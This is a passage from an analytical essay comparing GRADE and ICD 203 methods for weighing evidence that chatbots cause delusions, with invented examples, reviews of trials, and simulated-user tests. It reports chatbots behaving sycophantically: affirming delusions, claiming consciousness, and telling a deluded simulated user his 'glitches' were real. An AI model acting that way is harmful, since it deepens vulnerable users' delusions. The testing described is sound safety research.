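GRADE's defenders can object that these tests don't quite match what a rating now means. The objection is fair for the 2015 test, in which Gartlehner and colleagues checked whether an estimate would stay about the same size. Under the current definition, which the GRADE Working Group kept in *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (2025), a rating concerns whether the effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range, not its exact size. If later trials cut the estimate for Lark from 59 extra relapses per 1,000 people to 30, it would fall by about half but stay above the agency's threshold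 of 20. The objection is weaker for the 2024 results, because checking whether an effect keeps its direction and significance is close to checking which side of zero it lies on.

Both studies covered only randomised trials, which is the more serious limitation for anyone judging a chatbot. Gartlehner and colleagues used trials of treatments, and the 2024 study used pooled results from trials. Evidence from trials gets a very low rating when the trials have several defects or very serious ones, whereas case reports of AI-associated delusions get that rating because they have no comparison group. Neither study shows how often findings from case reports or patient records hold up. Djulbegovic and colleagues think GRADE may be better at separating trials from observational studies than at separating good trials from poor ones, but Cochrane reviews include too few observational studies to test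 this.

### Low certainty mistaken for no effect

Readers may take "very low certainty that a chatbot increases delusions" to mean that it probably doesn't. Suppose the only study of the chatbot Wren finds twice as many delusions among heavy users as among light ones, but reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence very low because the heavy users also slept badly and took more drugs. Wren's maker could then truthfully announce that there is no reliable evidence that Wren causes delusions. Many people would take this to mean that Wren is safe, even though there is no reliable evidence of that either.

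GRADE's guidance addresses this by requiring a separate rating for a claim of little or no effect, and for Wren that rating would be very low too. GRADE's summary tables also show the estimated effect next to the certainty, so a careful reader can see both.

But people often repeat GRADE's standard sentence for very low certainty and leave out the table that gives the estimate. The sentence would be the same for a poor study that found twice as many delusions and a poor study that found no difference. A regulator would want to know which result the study found and how likely it is that Wren does harm, but the sentence includes neither. Anyone who reports a very low rating should at least give the estimate in the same sentence.

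### Rare harms

GRADE's starting levels also put evidence about rare harms at a disadvantage. A trial large enough to detect a benefit may record only a handful of cases of a rare harm, so most of the evidence about that harm comes from non-randomised studies. These start at low certainty and gain no level for an increase as small as Wren's. An agency that required moderate certainty would probably never act on Wren's 30 extra delusions per million users.

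GRADE makes some allowance for this through the exception for harms that practically never occur without the exposure. Its guidance also advises caution about rating down for imprecision when the original risk is very low.

Observational studies have sometimes been badly wrong, which is the best reason for GRADE to start them at a low rating. Djulbegovic and colleagues recall that such studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and that millions of women were advised to take it as a result. Better evidence from a randomised trial then pointed towards harm. In studies of chatbots, confounding could cause the opposite error and make a harmless product look dangerous.

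This defence justifies caution about observational studies, but it doesn't help an agency detect a modest increase in a harm such as delusions, which have many other causes. The agency can accept that its evidence may never rate above low certainty, and decide in advance what it would do on that basis.

Reviewers can also be too generous with evidence about harms. In *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues checked whether the trials in 100 Cochrane reviews with an outcome rated high had gathered enough data to support the conclusion. They found a raised risk that chance had produced a false result for 38% of the outcomes, with 47% for harms and 12% for benefits. When they rated the doubtful outcomes again, they judged that 74% should not have been rated high under the existing guidance. The risk was highest for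 outcomes with few cases and a small absolute difference between the groups. A trial that counted delusions among chatbot users would probably have both, so a high-certainty finding that a chatbot does *not* increase delusions would be worth rechecking.

The number of people exposed also matters. Core GRADE bases its threshold on what patients consider important, and a single user might reasonably accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000. If all 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT faced that risk, about 80,000 of them would be harmed. A regulator could choose a threshold below 1 in 10,000, but then hardly any trial could show that the chatbot is safe.

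### Single cases and internal documents

A single well-documented case counts for little under GRADE. Suppose Ben's doctor knew him before he used Wren, has read all of his conversations with it, and saw Ben's delusion fade when he stopped using Wren and return when he started again. The doctor's account would be much stronger evidence that Wren caused harm than a newspaper story about a stranger. But both would normally be rated very low, which is GRADE's lowest rating, so the ratings wouldn't show the difference.

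Internal documents fit GRADE even less well. Suppose a leaked memo states that engineers knew an update had made Wren agree with delusions more often, and that the company kept the update because people spent longer talking to Wren. The memo has no participants, comparator or confidence interval, so GRADE's five reasons for rating down barely apply. The memo's value depends on whether it is genuine, whether its author was in a position to know, and whether the author had a motive to mislead, and GRADE has no step for checking any of these.

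A defender of GRADE could fairly reply that it was meant for comparing options for groups of patients, not for assessing such material. Ben's case concerns cause in one person and the memo concerns dangerous replies, so a regulator couldn't use either to estimate how much Wren raises the rate of delusions. The memo could still be of some use to reviewers. If it mentioned a trial that the company never published, they would have reason to suspect publication bias. If it explained how the update changed Wren's replies, they could better judge whether studies of the old version still apply.

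That reply is correct about the population effect. But the regulator has to judge from all the available evidence, and a genuine memo might reasonably change its view of Wren more than another small survey would. If the regulator considered only what GRADE can rate, it would have to ignore the memo. Intelligence analysts routinely work with documents like this and have developed rules for judging them.

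## Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence analysis (ICD 203)

ICD 203, an ODNI directive, covers every kind of source, including leaked documents like the Wren memo and informants who may be lying. Analysts must use all the relevant information available and describe its quality. They must then give a judgement even when the evidence is poor, and must not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A GRADE reviewer, by contrast, can write "we are very uncertain" and give no further judgement.

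### Describing the evidence

Analysts start with the quality and credibility of their sources. The directive lists factors that can affect these, including a source's motives, possible bias, expertise and access to the facts, the age of the information, and possible deception. It strongly encourages analysts to summarise the strengths and weaknesses of their sources as a whole and to explain which sources matter most to the conclusion.

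An analyst would want to know whether the Wren memo's author had seen the test results or only heard about them, and whether the person who leaked it had just lost their job. A press release from Wren's maker needs the same scrutiny. The company has better access to its own data than anyone else, but also a strong motive to present it favourably.

Analysts must also separate what their sources report from what they themselves assume or conclude. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Suppose an analyst concludes from hospital notes that Wren makes delusions worse. The analyst may be assuming that patients began their long conversations with Wren before their symptoms appeared. If the symptoms came first, the notes may show only that people in early psychosis use Wren a lot.

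The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations. For AI-associated delusions, these include drug use and an illness that was already developing. Where appropriate, analysts should name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgement. For example, if Wren's maker stopped it from agreeing with delusions and users still developed as many delusions as before, an analyst should be less inclined to blame Wren's agreement.

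### Two labels for a judgement

An analyst who expresses likelihood in words must choose from seven bands. Each band has two permitted terms, one from each of two sets, and ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the sets.

| Term | Alternative term | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
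| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for rarer harms. In the Wren example, 330 users in a million develop a delusion in a year. The average user's risk is therefore 0.033%, about a thirtieth of the scale's minimum, and an analyst would have to give the number instead. The scale's terms can still describe how likely it is that Wren raises the rate of delusions at all.

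The confidence level describes how good the basis for the judgement is. It can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the topic. Most agencies use three levels: high, moderate and low. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

The rule that analysts should state likelihood and confidence separately grew out of complaints. A paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University (NIU), written around 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), describes how senior officials struggled with assessments that mixed the two. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to use separate statements in the most important assessments. He argued that likelihood concerns the event, while confidence mainly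 reflects how far analysts trust their sources. The separation became a general rule in 2015.

Here is how the two labels could differ for prolonged use of Wren. The evidence is invented.

| Likelihood | Confidence level |
|---|---|
| Prolonged use of Wren probably increases delusions. | We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on 12 case reports and on what is known about lost sleep. |
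| Prolonged use of Wren probably increases delusions. | We have moderate confidence in this judgement because two large studies of patient records found an increase, although neither recorded drug use. |
| Prolonged use of Wren probably does not increase delusions. | We have moderate confidence in this judgement because a large study found no increase, although it lasted only three months. |

The top two judgements give the same likelihood, 55% to 80%, but a regulator might treat them differently. A single good study could easily overturn the judgement based on case reports, so it may be worth waiting for one. The bottom two have the same confidence level but opposite conclusions, so "moderate confidence" is meaningless unless the reader knows which judgement it describes.

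### Whether likelihood and confidence are separate

NIU illustrates the distinction with two invented countries. It calls it plausible to say, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical to say, with low confidence, that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade. "Almost certainly" means a likelihood of at least 95%. To get that high, an analyst must have ruled out nearly every way the invasion might not happen, and poor evidence can't do that.

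The problem arises at the ends of the scale for an arithmetic reason. Suppose low confidence means good new evidence could easily change the judgement. The likelihood an analyst assigns today should equal the average of the likelihoods they might assign after seeing that evidence, weighted by how probable each outcome is. If the average were different, they should revise their likelihood now.

An analyst who puts a judgement at 60% can still expect new evidence to change that estimate a lot. The evidence could be equally likely to lower it to 25% or raise it to 95%, because those average to 60%. But suppose an analyst at 97% thinks there is a 10% chance that new evidence will lower their estimate to 50%. Even if it rises to 100% in every other case, the average is only 95%, so 97% is too high. An analyst at 97% should therefore already think that new evidence is unlikely to lower the estimate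 much.

An analyst with poor evidence should stay close to the base rate rather than say 50%. If all they know about a man is that he uses Wren, they can still say that he has almost no chance of developing a delusion this year. That isn't a low-confidence judgement, because the rate among a million users is an excellent basis for it.

An analyst can have high confidence in a middling likelihood when an event could go either way. In the invented trials of Lark, 59 of the 370 patients who kept using it (16%) relapsed. If much larger trials found the same rate, an analyst could say with high confidence that a similar patient is very unlikely to relapse within a year, and further trials would hardly change the figure.

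Whether chatbot use increases delusions is a different kind of question, because the answer already exists and we just don't know it. As good evidence accumulates, the likelihood should move towards 0% or 100%, so "roughly even chance" with "high confidence" would be a strange result. For this question, a confidence level therefore adds little to "almost certain" and is most informative in the middle of the scale, where "likely" can rest on either weak or fairly good evidence.

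### How the labels have failed in practice

Intelligence analysts seldom used explicit confidence levels before the early 2000s. They then began using them more often but without defining them, including in the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The estimate was wrong, and the search after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. Readers would have had a better chance of questioning the estimate if analysts had explained the basis for each confidence level. Better definitions would not have improved the underlying evidence, however, and NIU does not blame the error on the confidence language.

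The 2007 directive required analysts to state a confidence level and explain it, but neither it nor the 2015 version defines the levels. Agencies wrote their own criteria. They all gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Two agencies could therefore agree completely about the evidence and still report different confidence levels. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, which NIU takes as a strong sign that the confusion had continued.

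NIU also describes an apparent default to "moderate" confidence in most assessments. This is understandable, because an analyst who reports low confidence may be asked why the assessment is worth reading, and one who reports high confidence will look foolish if it is wrong. But readers learn little from the label if most judgements get the same one.

Analysts may use the likelihood bands too little. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The analyst proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that the present scale requires overly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points.

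That objection exaggerates how fine the scale is, since "likely" alone covers 25 percentage points. The narrowest bands are at the ends, where small differences matter most, because a 5% risk is five times a 1% risk. The claim about how analysts use the scale is more worrying, although it is one person's recollection. If analysts write "likely" without the scale in mind, readers who look up the percentages will infer a precision that the writer didn't intend.

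It is also hard to check whether analysts have met the standards. ODNI has evaluators grade assessments on each of nine standards, most of them from poor to excellent. Tim van Gelder says his group, the SWARM Project, found that individual raters agreed poorly, but that agreement became reasonable when the ratings of three people working independently were combined. Some raters also felt that the method encouraged box-ticking, such as giving an assessment credit for listing assumptions even if it missed the important ones. Van Gelder cautions that outsiders don't know how well the method works on real intelligence assessments.

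### Words, percentages and letters

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried a numerical version of the two labels nearly forty years before the 2015 directive. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, explains that senior Pentagon officials were tired of vague phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

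In January 1976 the agency began adding a percentage to judgements in selected reports to show how likely each was to be right. It also added a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium and C for low). At the end of the trial, it surveyed 750 readers of one series of reports, and 128 replied. A majority favoured the percentages and thought they made the information more trustworthy. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency started giving percentages for all major judgements in that series and dropped the letters.

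This is modest evidence for using percentages. Only 17% of the readers replied, and those who liked the change may have been more likely to answer. The survey also measured whether readers liked the percentages, not whether they understood them. To test understanding, researchers would have to show "likely" to some readers and "likely (55–80%)" to others, then compare what percentage each group thought the writer meant. Even if percentages make readers trust a judgement more, that is a benefit only when the percentages are accurate.

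Analysts' reluctance to use numbers may be easier to overcome than it seems. According to a 1975 CIA handbook quoted by Marchio, analysts who were used to words switched to numbers fairly easily.

The failure of the letters is harder to interpret. A "C" could mean one informant with a history of lying or ten honest informants who saw very little, and a reader would respond differently to each. ICD 203 addresses this by requiring analysts to explain the basis for their judgements. Readers who found a bare letter boring might still have wanted that explanation.

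### The origin of COVID-19

The US assessments of COVID-19's origins are a hard test of both labels. In 2021 the intelligence agencies spent 90 days examining whether the virus first infected a person through contact with an animal or through a laboratory incident. According to ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinated the work, favoured a natural origin with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. Analysts at three other agencies could not agree on either explanation.

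The analysts who favoured a natural origin relied partly on a base rate. Earlier outbreaks of new diseases had come from animals, and many more hunters, farmers and traders than laboratory workers had contact with animals that might carry the virus. Those who favoured a laboratory incident gave more weight to the details of this case. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did risky research on coronaviruses, sometimes with inadequate precautions, and the first known clusters of cases were in the same city. The agencies also weighted intelligence reports and scientific papers differently.

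Most agencies could not go above low confidence because very little of the evidence favoured one hypothesis over the other. In a two-day exercise, analysts compared each report with both hypotheses. Most fitted both, and the analysts did not find the rest credible. ODNI (2023) later concluded that even the reports of several of the institute's researchers falling ill in autumn 2019 supported neither hypothesis, because many diseases could have caused the symptoms.

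In much of the evidence on AI-associated delusions, heavy chatbot use before a first episode of psychosis could be either a cause or an early sign. A hundred more cases with the same ambiguity would not help much, and an analyst would learn more from a few cases with a reliable record of whether the heavy use or the symptoms began first.

The COVID-19 assessments also broke the directive's wording rules. In ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the agencies "assess with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and "most likely" is not one of its permitted terms. With only two possible explanations, "most likely" could mean anything above 50%. Two agencies that put the likelihood of a natural origin at 55% and 45% would report opposite conclusions, even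 though their estimates differed by only 10 percentage points.

The 2023 report named the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Department of Energy as favouring a laboratory incident, but it gave no confidence levels. ProPublica reported moderate confidence for the FBI and low confidence for the Energy Department, relying on the Wall Street Journal for the latter. Without shared definitions, an outsider can't tell whether the FBI had better evidence or a lower threshold for "moderate".

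In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, judged with low confidence that COVID-19 most likely originated in a laboratory. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the agency based this judgement on a re-analysis of existing intelligence and still considered both a laboratory and a natural origin plausible. Senator Tom Cotton welcomed the finding and said that the most important thing was to "make China pay".

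Some later statements gave neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. For example, a summary in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes research at the Wuhan institute as "widely viewed" as the source of a laboratory leak. The agencies had been divided when they last reported. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memo that the campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. According to the memo, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural origin, while three agencies favoured a laboratory one.

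### Whether to keep confidence levels

NIU sets out four options for reform without choosing between them:

- **Reinforce** the present system by agreeing on clear definitions across all agencies and testing them before adoption.
- **Refine** it by rebuilding the idea of a confidence level, which may have lost its rigour when analysts borrowed it from statistics.
- **Replace** it with another way to measure and convey uncertainty.
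- **Do nothing.**

Reinforcing the ICD 203 guidance would make agencies' labels comparable, which would have helped readers of the COVID-19 assessments, but "almost certainly" would still be incompatible with "low confidence". NIU suspects that the problem lies in the underlying theory, in which case clearer guidance would not be enough.

Defenders of confidence levels can also point to COVID-19. By stating low confidence, the CIA warned readers not to make too much of its change of mind, and the warning reached the public. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* and Klepper's article both had "low confidence" in their headlines. The January 2025 memo also recorded that two agencies had changed their confidence levels in some judgements because of new reporting. If analysts had reported only likelihood, they would have had no simple way to show that their evidence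 had become better or worse while their conclusion stayed the same.

The agencies' disagreement isn't necessarily a failure, and hiding it behind a single agreed answer would have been worse. The 2021 assessment also helped readers, whichever hypothesis they favoured, by listing information that could change the agencies' views, such as where the earliest patients worked and whether a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus before the outbreak.

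Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief defends the directive more broadly, arguing that analysts' methods for showing their work and managing uncertainty distinguish them from commercial competitors. It proposes updating the standards while keeping their core, and warns that they could turn into a bureaucratic performance. This is a good argument for describing sources and considering alternatives, but it doesn't show that three undefined confidence levels are the best way to express the result.

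The rules on likelihood and confidence appear not to have changed in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives* still dated ICD 203 to January 2015. Technical amendments since 2015 have dealt with other matters, such as annual training for analysts.

### How GRADE's certainty differs from ICD 203's confidence

Neither GRADE's certainty ratings nor ICD 203's confidence levels are likelihoods. The two scales also describe different things, although both run from low to high and depend on the quality of evidence.

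| | GRADE certainty | ICD 203 confidence level | ICD 203 likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | How sure one can be that an effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range | How good the basis for a judgement is | How probable an event or claim is |
| Covers | Effects of one option compared with another | Any judgement | Any judgement about what is or will be the case |
| Scale | Four levels | Three levels, undefined | Seven bands from 1% to 99% |
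| How to reach it | A starting level, then reasons to rate down or up | No set procedure | No set procedure |

GRADE's definition of certainty sounds like a likelihood, but a very low rating doesn't mean that a claim is unlikely. A likelihood near 0% means that the claim is almost certainly false, while very low certainty means only that the evidence can't settle the matter. Two people could both rate the certainty that chatbots increase delusions as very low, yet put the likelihood at 30% and 70% because they disagree about how plausible the mechanism is.

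Certainty and confidence can also differ. Suppose the only studies of Wren are case reports, and reviewers rate the certainty of a population effect as very low. An intelligence analyst would also consider the leaked memo and the company's own test results. If the memo proved genuine, the analyst could reasonably have high confidence that Wren gives dangerous replies, a claim that GRADE was not designed to assess. The analyst's confidence in the population effect might still be low, because the memo does not show how many users came to harm.

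GRADE's advantage over ICD 203 is its published procedure, which lets a reader find the step at which two reviewers disagreed. Analysts who follow ICD 203 can use a wider range of evidence and state how likely a conclusion is, but the directive has no equivalent procedure for choosing a confidence level.

The word "likely" has different meanings in the two systems. In GRADE's standard wording, "prolonged chatbot use likely increases delusions" means that the certainty of the evidence is moderate. Under ICD 203, it means that the likelihood is between 55% and 80%, and the evidence could be good or poor. A regulator who receives both kinds of report needs to know which system each writer used.

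## Trials on people and tests of chatbot behaviour

Several research teams have run randomised trials in which people talked to a chatbot for weeks. These trials measured loneliness, mood and attachment to the chatbot, but not delusions. Other researchers have posed as deluded users and recorded how chatbots reply. These tests address delusions much more directly, but they have no participants who could be harmed.

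### What randomisation removes and what it leaves

When researchers assign people to a chatbot at random, those who sleep badly, take stimulants or are already falling ill end up in each group in roughly equal numbers. This deals with confounding, even by factors nobody thought to measure, and with reverse causation, because an emerging illness cannot influence who gets the chatbot. Chance differences between the groups remain, especially in small trials. Confounding can return if people drop out because of the chatbot, or if researchers compare participants by something the participants chose.

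*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI that had both of these problems. The researchers asked US adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

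The differences between these groups were tiny. Voice users ended the month less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one on a five-point scale. People who had personal conversations were 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than people who could talk about anything, but slightly less dependent. Fang and colleagues adjusted these figures for minutes of use. Because the voices led people to talk for longer, the adjusted figures leave out any effect that a voice has through longer use.

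More worryingly, for each standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) of extra daily use, dependence was 0.10 points higher and loneliness 0.03 points higher, and people also socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the small fall in loneliness across all groups. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

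Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days running or sent very few messages. Anyone who stopped because talking to ChatGPT upset them would therefore be missing from the results. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports further findings from the same trial, so a reviewer should not count it as independent evidence.

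### Newer trials, including one that found a benefit

Two larger trials varied the chatbot's behaviour and kept most of their participants. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. One version was sycophantic, meaning it affirmed whatever the user thought, one was neutral, and one challenged the user. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which agreeing with the user could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

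The sycophantic group became less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20), which researchers usually call small. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth, rather than its agreement with users, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to make it friendlier and more personal or colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Those who used the friendlier versions felt 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale,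 when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

A smaller trial did find a benefit. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Compared with the group that had no intervention, the therapy chatbot group improved by 2.7 points more on a 27-point depression questionnaire (d = 0.47) and the ChatGPT group by 2.5 points more (d = 0.44). Both gains are below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest important change. A second depression scale and the measures of anxiety and well-being showed no clear difference. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey, and everyone rated their own symptoms knowing which group they were in,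 so hope or disappointment could account for some of the difference.

Other trials suggest modest benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that after six weeks, students with a well-being app were in a better mood than students without it (d = 0.33). *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials of chatbots that deliver a standard talking therapy and found less depression (d = 0.40). Eight trials measured anxiety and showed almost no effect. A regulator deciding whether chatbots do more harm than good should count these benefits, but they are not evidence that chatbots don't cause delusions.

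### Rating the trials on delusions

The running question is whether using a chatbot of GPT-4o's generation for an hour or more a day increases delusions within twelve months, compared with little or no use. The rating for the trials starts at high.

Kuta and colleagues' trial has a serious risk of bias, but the trial was small. About 84% of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot users completed every session, and 89% of Kirk and colleagues' participants completed the study. These two trials would carry most of the weight, so a reviewer could reasonably leave the rating unchanged. Fang and colleagues' trial can't answer this question because it has no comparison with little or no use.

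The trials also don't conflict on well-being, the outcome they share. The two larger trials found no improvement, and Kuta and colleagues found no significant improvement. Kuta and colleagues did find less depression, which makes the results look more inconsistent than they are.

A reviewer would probably not rate the evidence down for publication bias, though company involvement is a reason to check trial registers for missing studies. Four of the MIT trial's authors worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI staff removed personal details from the conversations before MIT received them. Kuta and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot that has the same parent company as an app through which they recruited participants. However, both teams registered their plans in advance, and Fang and colleagues published results that look bad for heavy use of ChatGPT. No one from the companies that made the models was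 an author on the two larger trials.

Indirectness is a much bigger problem, starting with the choice of participants. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to protect them from distress. The larger trials recruited from the general public, where few people are prone to psychosis. If chatbots harm mainly vulnerable people, these trials mostly studied the wrong participants.

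Participants also spent far too little time with the chatbots. Those in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day passes that total on the third day. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after each conversation, so a shared story could not develop between the user and the chatbot over several weeks, as it did in many reported cases of AI-associated delusions.

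Loneliness and social satisfaction are stand-ins for delusions, the outcome that matters, and nobody has shown that a change in either predicts them. Two other measures are more closely related to delusions. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how certain they felt of their own views, and the sycophantic group was no more certain than the neutral group. This is mildly reassuring, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Thinking that AI may be conscious isn't a delusion, but a conviction that the chatbot is conscious recurs in the reported cases.

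OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. That doesn't count against the trials here, because the question is about GPT-4o's generation, but it would if a regulator asked about a current model. The participants, exposure and outcomes already justify lowering the rating two levels, to low, and imprecision lowers it further.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a trial follows *n* chatbot users and none of them develops a delusion. If each person's true risk is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The upper 95% limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when *np* is about 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

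Kuta and colleagues assigned 104 people to a chatbot and reported no adverse events. The upper limit is 3/104, so the chatbot could still seriously harm nearly 3 in 100 users within three weeks. If psychiatrists had examined all 981 people in the MIT trial and found no new delusions, the limit would still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 2.4 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop delusions. Pooling such small trials doesn't help much. The ten trials of therapy chatbots for depression had 1,301 participants in total, including the comparison groups.

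The same rule gives the number of people needed to see even one case of a rare harm. If a chatbot causes delusions in 1 in 10,000 users, a trial needs about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of recording a case. In more than three years of hospital records, Bergson and colleagues found that psychosis worsened with chatbot use in 0.013% of mental health patients. At that rate, researchers would have to follow about 23,000 patients to be 95% sure of seeing one such case.

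One case would prove little, because some people develop delusions without a chatbot. In the Wren example, the base rate is 3 in 10,000 a year. If a chatbot added another 1 in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 people in each group would average 12 cases among users and 9 among non-users, and chance alone often produces a gap of three. The trial would need about 550,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 5.5 million in each to detect Wren's smaller excess of 30 in a million.

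Researchers could avoid needing such large samples by recruiting people at high risk. The invented trials of Lark could detect an effect with only 370 people in each group because about one in ten participants relapsed even after cutting down. But researchers exclude high-risk people to protect them, which makes a trial more ethical and also nearly useless for detecting delusions.

The real trials recorded no delusions and included a few thousand people at most, so their results are compatible with a large increase, a large decrease or no effect. The final rating is very low, both for the claim that chatbots increase delusions and for the claim that they don't.

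### Tests with a simulated user

Researchers can study dangerous conversations without endangering anyone if they write the user's side themselves. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues invented Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. One researcher played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant, an OpenAI model. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

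Nicholls and colleagues gave this conversation to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side itself. They then sent a new message from Lee, such as one saying he planned to stop his psychiatric medication or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. They tested each of 12 such messages with no history, after the first 50 turns and after all 116 turns, and tested four more only after all 116. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety. The risk score covers behaviour such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and the safety score covers behaviour such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

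| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose with the length of the history, from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. With no history it denied being conscious, but with the full history it claimed to be an emergent mind. When Lee asked whether he was unwell, it assured him that the "glitches" were real. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead intervened more strongly as the history grew. A short test would therefore have understated GPT-4o's risk in long conversations and overstated the risk of the other two models.

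The experiment gave every model the same history and the same messages, a strength that is rare in this field, so differences in the replies must come from the models or from chance. Chance is a modest concern. The researchers collected only one reply per model for each combination of message and history, but they repeated two of these combinations five times and got largely consistent replies.

It is harder to know how far the results extend beyond Lee. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) objects that the study covered few models, used a loosely controlled script and did not make AI itself an object of the delusion. The last objection seems overstated, since Anima claimed to be conscious and Lee grew more dependent on it. More importantly, each model inherited a history that another model had helped to write, and a safer model might never have let the conversation get that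 far. The test therefore shows how a model behaves once a delusion is established, but not how often it would help to establish one.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 kinds of simulated user. Each kind combined one of five psychological vulnerabilities with one of six things a user might want, such as validation or help with a risky plan. An AI model played each user three times with each chatbot, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

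Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. But Claude models had also played the users and done the scoring. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They think this rules out favouritism. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because GPT-5's 3.02 came from a Claude scorer and so isn't directly comparable with the 1.9.

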